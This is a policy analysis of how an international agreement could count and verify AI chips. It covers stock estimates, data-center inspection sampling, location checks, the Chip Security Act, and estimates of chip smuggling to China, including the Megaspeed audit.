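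### Could an intelligence agency get within 5 percent?

One proposed deal would have the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips, which would avoid the difficulty of monitoring what the chips do. In an online discussion, its proposer thought that each side's intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other's stock to within 5 percent without much trouble, and that this would be accurate enough for a minimal deal. This was partly because the proposer expected that governments wouldn't start actively hiding chips until quite late, so ordinary business records would exist.

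Another participant replied that 5 percent was plausible, even likely, but that it was hard to be confident. They cited the gap between SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates for Huawei and doubted that either country's agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. They added that distrust would also be a problem, especially if negotiators were short of time.

The reply then showed why a small counting error matters more when a deal destroys a larger share of the chips. Suppose a country has 1 million chips and a deal is supposed to leave it with 10 percent, or 100,000. If its rival's count missed 5 percent, the country keeps another 50,000, which leaves it with 15 percent of its original stock and 50 percent more than intended. (If it destroyed exactly 90 percent of the 950,000 chips its rival knew about, it would keep 145,000.) Under a deal to destroy half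 the chips, the same 50,000 would raise the remainder by at most about a tenth. Under a deal to destroy 99 percent, the country would keep around 60,000 chips instead of 10,000.

If the rival instead overestimates the stock by 5 percent, an honest country will be unable to account for 50,000 chips that never existed, and the rival may conclude that the country is cheating.

The public evidence suggests that 5 percent is optimistic, at least for China's stock. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. One author added up supplies, and the other estimated how much computing China's AI models need. They reached nearly the same central figure but say they would be shocked if it were very precise. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on China's verified AI systems as a lower bound because so much of the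 country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Spies could narrow the range, perhaps by a lot if they obtained Huawei's production records. China's agencies have an easier job counting American chips because American companies report so much to their investors, but even Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate was 15 percent below Nvidia's figure.

The size of a 5 percent error also depends heavily on whose stock is being estimated. For the world at the end of 2025, it was 1 million H100-equivalents. China had about 2.8 million available, but about 1 million of those were in other countries, where Chinese companies used them remotely. That left about 1.8 million on Chinese territory, and 5 percent of that is 90,000. An analyst who knew only the world total to within 5 percent couldn't rule out that the entire error was in China, where it would amount to more than half the country's stock. Such an estimate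 would be almost no help in judging whether China's declaration was complete.

Even an error of 90,000 H100-equivalents is far too large for an agreement with limits as low as MIRI's. The same percentage error for both countries would also leave them unequally secure. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, a 5 percent error on its stock would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents, eight times the same percentage error for China. Chinese negotiators might reasonably demand a more accurate count of American chips than they offered of their own.

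### What a halt would change

While factories keep running, the total grows faster than analysts can measure it. If companies sell 25 million H100-equivalents a year, a total of 45 million grows by 5 percent in about five weeks. Amazon's February 2026 disclosure of its Trainium2 sales mostly covered 2025, which had ended more than a month earlier. After a halt, such late information would still be useful because the total would no longer be growing. Analysts could take a year to reconcile sales, memory orders and customs records without starting again each quarter. That would largely remove the time pressure that worried the skeptic in the online discussion.

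Halting sooner would also limit the size of the error. An error of 5 percent would be 1 million H100-equivalents for the stock at the end of 2025 and more than 2 million for a stock of 45 million. Registering each new chip at the factory would limit the error almost as well.

Closing Huawei's suppliers would not reveal whether Huawei made 200,000 or 800,000 chips in 2025, and it could make the answer harder to find. While a plant is running, inspectors can measure what share of its chips pass testing and judge whether its old records are believable. They can't do this after it shuts down, when its engineers will find other jobs and its scrap will eventually be cleared out. An agreement to stop production should therefore require factories to preserve their test logs, scrap and delivery records from the first day, and should let inspectors watch the last batches being made.

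## Checking the declared data centers

Arvenia's declaration lists buildings and a chip count for each, and inspectors have to visit the buildings to check it. AI chips are concentrated enough that a manageable number of visits would cover most of the world's computing power, although the last few percent would take much longer.

### Where the chips are

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and Google owns the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them in its own TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

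The United States has received 72 percent of new computing power since 2022, and its share is rising. It was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data. The report puts China's share at 18 percent by number of chips, but about 10 percent by computing power. Because chips in China are weaker on average, inspectors there would have to check nearly twice as many chips as the world average for the same amount of computing power.

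The chips are much less concentrated by building. The largest AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its computing equipment could draw 946 megawatts. If each Nvidia Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and does the work of 2.5 H100s, the site can power about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly 2.5 percent of a world stock of 45 to 50 million. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

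Some chips are not in a data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler, and that installation can then take weeks or months. If the delay averages two months and companies sell 25 million H100-equivalents a year, about 4 million are in assembly plants, trucks and unopened crates at any time. Inspectors would have to visit those places too. After a halt, this backlog would shrink as companies installed the last deliveries.

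### The largest sites first

MIRI's timetable for registering clusters starts with the largest and ends with the smallest, in the second year. Scher and colleagues expect this order to cover most chips quickly because they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution. They fitted the distribution to data on AI supercomputers from Pilz and colleagues. In such a distribution, the number of clusters rises by the same factor with every tenfold drop in size. If that factor is below ten, most clusters are small but most chips are in large ones.

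The table shows an invented world of H100s in which the factor is four. The dates are from MIRI's timetable.

| Chips per cluster | Clusters | Total chips | Registered by | Share of all chips registered so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 200,000 | 50 | 10,000,000 | Day 1 | 61% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4,000,000 | Day 1 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 800 | 1,600,000 | Day 10 | 95% |
| 200 | 3,200 | 640,000 | Day 100 | 98% |
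| 20 | 12,800 | 256,000 | Year 2 | 100% |

On the first day, inspectors would register 250 of about 17,000 clusters, which together hold 85 percent of the chips. Registering the smallest clusters, which hold less than 2 percent of the chips, would take until the second year.

The result is sensitive to the factor. If it were eight instead of four, the sites registered on the first day would hold only 54 percent of the chips. Small clusters rarely make the news, so public data probably undercount them. The real factor may therefore be higher than the one Scher and colleagues fitted.

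The draft agreement would require clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move into larger monitored sites, so that inspectors would not have to keep visiting thousands of small ones. Owners could keep using their chips remotely. In the invented world, 896,000 chips would have to move. An H100 uses 700 watts, and a whole data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the new sites would need about 1.25 gigawatts in total, in the same range as the largest AI data center today. A halt would make this space easier to find, because companies would have half-built data centers and no new chips to put in them. Without a halt, they would want the space for their own new chips.

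### What inspectors do at a site

Suppose Arvenia declares 40,000 H100s at one of its data centers. Under MIRI's draft, the register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers if they have them, and the connections between them. Arvenia would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

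Inspectors need to arrive before an owner has time to prepare. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes an American anti-smuggling bill for allowing "periodic" audits, because the owner can move incriminating equipment out before the auditors arrive unless visits are random or at very short notice. Under a chip agreement, the owner could also bring borrowed chips in.

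On arrival, inspectors take a copy of the register, which the owner can't edit, and pick serial numbers from that copy at random. For each one, a technician slides out the server at the listed position and an inspector checks that the serial number on the hardware matches. Because a dummy board can carry a convincing label, inspectors should also have some of the chips run a calculation with a known answer and time how long it takes.

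If a fraction f of the listed chips is absent and inspectors check n of them at random, then

**chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip. At this data center, 1 percent is 400 chips, about as many as a developer would need to do, in a month, the amount of training that MIRI proposes to ban.

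The number of checks inspectors need depends on the fraction of chips missing, f, and hardly at all on the size of the site. For a 95 percent chance of finding a gap, they need about 3 ÷ f checks. The same 300 checks would therefore be enough to find a 1 percent gap at a site with 200,000 chips, where 1 percent is 2,000 chips. Finding a gap of 400 chips at that site would take about 1,500 checks. Finding 16 missing chips among Arvenia's 40,000 would take about 7,500 checks, or nearly a fifth of the chips there. Random checks suit an agreement aimed at large training runs, but under MIRI's limits inspectors would have to rely much more on making sure that no chips left the building.

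A cheating government would be least likely to get caught if it took chips from its largest sites. If it removed 1,400 chips from a site with 200,000, inspectors who checked 300 chips would miss the removal about 12 percent of the time. If it took the same number from a site with 20,000, they would almost certainly detect it. Inspectors should therefore check more chips at larger sites, even though the formula seems to allow the same number everywhere.

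A mismatch between the register and the racks doesn't prove cheating, because technicians replace failed chips and may forget to record the change. If they forget to update half a percent of the entries, 300 checks will find at least one mismatch 78 percent of the time. To tell errors from theft, inspectors could require the owner to keep every failed chip in a locked room until inspectors have matched its serial number to the register. A halt in production would help because replacements could then come only from spares already on the register, so an unknown serial number in a rack would be very hard to explain.

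Before leaving, inspectors close the racks with numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened them, and install cameras on the racks and doors. On the next visit, they can concentrate on racks with broken seals instead of checking every rack again. Guarding the exits matters most in the first weeks, before the register is complete. MIRI's draft would send domestic and international personnel to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone taking chips out, with aerial surveillance as a backup. H100 servers commonly hold eight chips, so 400 chips fill 50 servers, which might fit in a truck or two. Sixteen chips fill only two servers, so to catch removals that small, guards would also have to search vans and repair crews.

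### Counting the same chip twice

Two Arvenian data centers each list 10,000 H100s, but Arvenia has secretly moved 2,000 of them to a third site. Inspectors visit the first data center on Monday and find all 10,000 chips. During the week, Arvenia trucks 2,000 of those chips to the second data center, so the inspectors find 10,000 there on Friday too. They have counted 20,000 chips, but the two data centers hold only 18,000.

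Serial numbers should expose this trick, because the borrowed chips would have the wrong numbers for the second site. But Arvenia could change the labels during the week. Inspectors could attach their own tags that break when removed, or seal the first site's racks before leaving. A stronger method is to have each chip answer a random challenge using a secret key stored inside it, because relabeling the chip would not change the key.

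Inspectors could also count both sites on the same day. They wouldn't have to do this for every site in a country, which would take a huge staff. If they visit a few sites at once and the government doesn't know in advance which ones, it can't safely lend chips from any site.

A halt would leave borrowing servers from elsewhere as the main way to fill a gap in the count, but it would also make borrowing easier to notice. A busy data center receives new servers all the time, so an extra delivery attracts little attention. After a halt, inspectors would have reason to question any server delivery that wasn't part of an approved transfer.

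### Checking locations from a distance

Location checks could help inspectors confirm where chips are between visits. A trusted server sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Singapore, a reply that fast shows that the chip is not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away.

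An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. This is the method's main advantage over GPS. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that such checks are much less precise than GPS but difficult to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. It also finds that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry.

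*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes how CSET researchers compared this method with the alternatives. They looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer a chip's location from nearby networks were not secure enough, and some had other problems. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

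This is good evidence for using location checks against smugglers, but it doesn't apply well to a chip agreement. Export officials want to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, while treaty inspectors want to know whether it has left a particular building, perhaps for a secret site across town. Even with a trusted server inside the data center, a reply that arrives within a tenth of a millisecond could come from a chip 15 kilometers away. Location checks could detect a state moving chips to another province, but inspectors would need seals and cameras to detect shorter moves.

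A government also has more ways to cheat than a smuggler. If its engineers extracted a chip's secret key, they could leave a cheap device in the data center to answer signals in the chip's place. They could also disconnect the chip and report it as broken. An undeclared chip can run in a secret facility without answering any signals.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious problem for export controls but a smaller one for a count, which only has to establish that the chip exists and where it is. Inspectors would need other methods to find out what the chip was doing.

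### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some of these checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make sure that exported AI chips have a way to detect illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, it was one of three chip bills that senators planned to add to the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

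The bill was not yet law in early December, but Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last that lawmakers needed to attach them to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

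The requirement is looser than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in August 2025 would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. The committee version from March 2026 requires a mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department could accept timed signals or on-site audits. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists another option, in which an American company periodically certifies that it still controls all its chips. That might satisfy American officials, but a rival government would have little reason to trust it.

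The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That account comes from Foster, who supports the bill, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia has publicly objected to backdoors and kill switches in its chips. The bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for kill switches or for limits on where a chip will run, according to *The Chip Security Act* by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill.

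The bill's biggest limitation for a world count is that it covers only exports and transfers abroad. It leaves out the chips in the United States, where most of the computing power is, and the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. If production stopped before then, there would be few new chips to export, and the rule would apply mainly to old chips that were transferred.

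### Adding security to old chips

If computing capacity keeps growing at its current rate, chips with built-in protection against tampering could make up most of the world's computing power within a few years of their release. A halt before that release would leave inspectors with existing chips, most of which were not designed to provide evidence that a hostile government would trust.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop security mechanisms that could withstand covert cheating by a capable state, although less secure versions might be ready in months. Getting secure new chips into use might then take about four years. Scher and colleagues think owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking the chips. On those figures, retrofitting would be faster than waiting for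 new chips, so a halt would delay better security less than it first appears.

I would be cautious about that estimate if the retrofit involved hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten counted about 20 million chips, and fitting a part to each within two years would mean modifying more than 27,000 chips a day. Software updates are much faster, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could resist a determined state. They also note that owners could decline an update, and they suggest bundling it with security patches that owners want. At declared sites, inspectors could make the update compulsory.

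Export officials have an easier task and could start sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out methods that regulators could put in place in about a year. But an agreement would also need the cooperation of Google, Huawei and every other company whose chips it covered, because each would probably have to update its own software. China would be reluctant to install an American update on its Nvidia chips without studying the code, and the United States would feel the same about Chinese software in its data centers. So for the first few years, inspectors would depend mainly on guards, seals and cameras.

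### Comparison with nuclear inspections

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for inspections on this scale. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

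In the invented world, 1,050 clusters have at least 2,000 chips each, which is about 1.5 times the number of sites the IAEA monitors. Visiting the largest 250 four times a year would take 1,000 visits annually, many more than under START I but not an absurd number. Visiting all 17,000 clusters once a year would take about 47 visits a day. MIRI's plan therefore depends heavily on moving the small clusters into larger sites.

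The visits would also be fairly long. If a pair of inspectors needs 15 minutes per chip, checking 300 chips takes 75 hours, so five pairs would need about two days. In some ways the work is easier than at a nuclear plant, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers, while nuclear inspectors may have to measure powders and liquids and allow for material stuck in the pipes. But chips are easier to carry away, and they don't emit radiation that a detector at the door could pick up.

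A halt would greatly reduce this workload. At 25 million H100-equivalents a year, companies install almost 70,000 every day, and without a halt inspectors would have to register and seal all of them while working through the old ones. After a halt, the work would be heaviest in the first two years and then fall, because by then inspectors would mostly be checking seals and watching exits. The agency could hire temporary staff for the first count instead of growing with the industry. If production continued, registering chips at the factory would make new ones easier to check, but someone would still have to confirm that each one had arrived.

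All of this work tests only whether a declaration is correct, because inspectors draw their samples from the state's own list. A government that expected thorough inspections would try to hide its chips before the first inspector arrived. Removing chips from a sealed and guarded building is risky, but leaving them off the declaration creates no risk of detection at the sites inspectors visit.

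## Finding smuggled and gray-market chips

Some AI chips were already missing from official records before anyone drafted an agreement. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have responded by sending chips there through other countries. A chip is diverted once it leaves its legal sales channel. Many diverted chips pass through a gray market, where dealers resell them without the maker's approval.

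Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee he believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Inspectors under a chip agreement would want these chips declared, and they would need a rough estimate of their number.

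### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the total smuggled to China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3 percent of the world's stock at that time and roughly a third of the computing power in China. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

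In a world count, a 5 percent error would be enough to hide all the smuggled chips in the central estimate. Smuggled chips matter much more in a count of China's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, while the interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million wide. If China declared 1.5 million, the declaration could be complete or leave out almost half of the country's stock.

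Epoch AI used two methods, one based on chips leaving legal channels and the other on chips for sale in China. For the first, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of that capacity. In one, Nvidia could not find 50,000 chips when it audited the cloud company Megaspeed. The other involves Supermicro, an American server maker.

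U.S. authorities arrested a Supermicro co-founder and two colleagues in March 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors claim that most of the servers ended up in China, but explicitly trace only $510 million worth there. Supermicro fired several employees after its own investigation and claims senior management did not know about the transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*.

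Epoch AI has to correct the sum of the allegations in both directions, because some are false or exaggerated and much smuggling goes unnoticed. A simplified version of its calculation is

**smuggled = alleged × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects**

Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of these ranges plus the smaller cases total about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate, which leaves about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if investigators detect 25 percent of smuggling, 1.5 million if they detect 10 percent, and 190,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

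The range comes mostly from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI bases its median of 25 percent partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It reasons that smugglers who keep trading may eventually get caught, and that investigators can then uncover their earlier deals. This is sensible but still a guess. Epoch AI also gives two different upper limits for the rate, 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a footnote.

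Dividing by a low detection rate also makes the estimate very sensitive to individual cases. If every Megaspeed chip turned out to be safely in a warehouse, the simplified estimate would fall from about 600,000 to about 430,000.

The resale method relies on counting dealers in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise openly and journalists can count them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers selling 204 to 12,000 chips each.

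If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips a year, they would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI thinks about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass these dealers because the final user arranges the import, which would raise the total to about 146,000. But the low ends of the ranges for the number of dealers and sales per dealer give fewer than 8,000 chips sold through dealers, and the high ends give 1.8 million. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

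The two methods should give the same answer, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legal channel and reach a buyer, and their results do overlap. Epoch AI averages them, which produces a narrower interval than either method alone. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are unrelated. But both methods rely on what journalists happened to find, and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, so the real range of uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

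### Other estimates

Two other groups have published estimates, and the totals are fairly close. CNAS, a Washington think tank, covered 2024, and ChinaTalk added 2025.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 136,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | used the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 |

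Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's largely because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips. For 2025, Epoch counts 30 percent more chips but 54 percent more computing capacity.

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups built on each other's work. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale method borrows CNAS's assumptions about dealers and their sales. The intervals are also so wide that the estimates could hardly disagree. ChinaTalk's 90 percent interval runs from 193,500 to more than 1.3 million. A single piece of news can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of the Supermicro case.

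None of these estimates goes beyond the end of 2025, and smuggling has probably continued since then. They may also be too low for the years they cover. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a news report, based on two unnamed people, that one network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That would be about half of Epoch AI's central estimate, although Epoch AI may have already counted some of them under Megaspeed.

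The estimates also cover only China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. Their claims don't prove that they delivered any chips, but inspectors couldn't assume that every diverted chip stayed in China.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Customs data provide evidence that doesn't depend on dealers or indictments. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz writes in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that this gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips at the same prices as in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 100,000 chips, or 180,000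 H100-equivalents. That is more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling.

The gap could have innocent causes. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by the destination the seller gives. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to a trader in Singapore who resold them to China, China could record them as imports from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded them as exports to Singapore. A gap of this size is worth investigating, but it doesn't show how many of the servers contained banned chips.

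It does suggest that Chinese officials may have better records of some smuggled chips than the countries the chips passed through. If China joined an agreement and wanted to comply, its customs records would be a good place to start looking for those chips.

Searching for documents that name the chips turns up much less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. That is less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. It also found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

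Another way to spot diverted chips is to check whether the buyer has enough power to run them. The Bangkok company that reportedly received the Supermicro servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity to run them, as Grunewald points out, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who had asked where the company planned to run the servers would have had good reason to be suspicious. But this check works only for large diversions, because a few hundred chips need less than a megawatt and wouldn't stand out.

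### Megaspeed: counting one customer's chips

Singapore-based Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centers in Southeast Asia and rents them to Chinese companies. That business is generally legal. U.S. officials suspect that some of its chips ended up in China, which Megaspeed denies. The case is the best public example of an attempt to draw up a stock balance for a single owner.

From 2023 through November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting that Grunewald summarizes. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the U.S. government's request and found about 86,000:

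**136,000 imported − 86,000 found = 50,000 not found**

More than a third of the chips were missing from the count. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips were mostly Blackwells and together amounted to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

The government had started investigating well before the audit. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The November 2026 statement announces no charges against the company.

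Nvidia has given several accounts of where the chips were. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). In December, it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it didn't say how many chips they held. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. Huang went further in November 2026 and said the company had counted every one.

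Megaspeed denied wrongdoing on December 23, 2025. It said that the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

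Bloomberg's later reporting, which Stanciuc summarizes, casts doubt on Nvidia's count. Nvidia told U.S. officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. It also gave officials a count of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 chips that the audit missed. If they are, that could explain why Nvidia first thought nothing was missing, since its sales list would have totaled 86,000 chips, the same number its auditors found.

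The import records don't fit Nvidia's account well either. Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. A spokesman said Commerce had allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacements after the ban, but those seem unlikely to explain such a large delivery. If the GB300s arrived after Nvidia's staff made their count, they could be an innocent explanation for about a third of the missing 50,000 chips.

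Huang also told the Senate hearing that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion, but that some of the equipment was still in boxes (IANS, *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, 2026; see also Forlini, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. If the unopened boxes led to the June 2025 ban, Nvidia knew months before its audit that its staff had not seen all the equipment.

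Huang has also become more cautious about what happened to the chips. On December 1, he wrote to House committees that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later, in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he wrote only, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) notes that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the later version. Huang also told the Senate that Nvidia still had teams looking into the matter, which suggests that the company had not yet accounted for every chip.

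### What a gap can mean

The public evidence doesn't establish where the 50,000 chips were. Some or all of them may have been in storage, which would be normal for a company that was expanding quickly. Poor records could also create a gap, for example if the customs data included a shipment that was later canceled. Or someone may have sent the chips to China. Each explanation could account for some of the chips.

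Inspectors could tell these explanations apart by checking serial numbers. They would cross off every chip they found in a server or an unopened box, then ask the seller, the shipper and the customer for proof of what happened to each remaining chip.

Nvidia was unusually well placed to do this because it designed the chips, had access to sales records and could threaten to stop supplying the customer. But it also had a commercial reason to hope that nothing was wrong, and it apparently couldn't make Megaspeed open the boxes. Inspectors under an agreement would probably start with worse records, but they would have a legal right to look inside, and refusing them would itself be a violation.

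They would also need a more exact answer than "substantially" all. If Nvidia had found 99 percent of the missing chips, 500 would still be missing, far too many for an agreement with limits as low as MIRI's.

### Looking for diverted chips after a halt

A halt would have made the Megaspeed count easier. More than 17,000 chips arrived the same month Nvidia declared its count complete, so the correct total was still changing. After a halt, deliveries of that size would be rare.

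A halt would also give investigators time to catch up. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the question of diversion was still open in December 2026. Over that period, the world's stock of computing power grew more than fourfold. At that pace, new cases can appear much faster than investigators resolve old ones. According to the joint statement, seventeen defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, a small number for a trade worth billions of dollars.

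But a halt could also make old cases harder to solve. Epoch AI argues that the detection rate is fairly high because smugglers who keep trading eventually get caught, which exposes their earlier deals. If the supply of new chips ended and some smugglers quit, investigators would lose those chances to discover past deals and would depend more on old invoices, shipping records and informants. Governments should therefore require sellers and shippers to keep those records from the first day of a halt, as factories would have to keep their production logs.

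Either way, inspectors would still have to find the chips that smugglers had already moved, or persuade their owners to come forward.

### Why diverted chips are hard to declare

The owner of a diverted chip may be afraid to declare it, because doing so would give prosecutors evidence. Authorities in Southeast Asia are now pursuing these cases. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would hold more than 7,000 chips at eight per server.

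In China, where reselling the chips is legal, an owner has less reason to fear the local police but might still worry that the United States would impose sanctions or cut off the owner's legal supplies. Declaring a serial number could also expose other people, because Nvidia's records might identify the first buyer and investigators could trace the chip from there. A dealer who had promised customers discretion would not want them to declare their chips.

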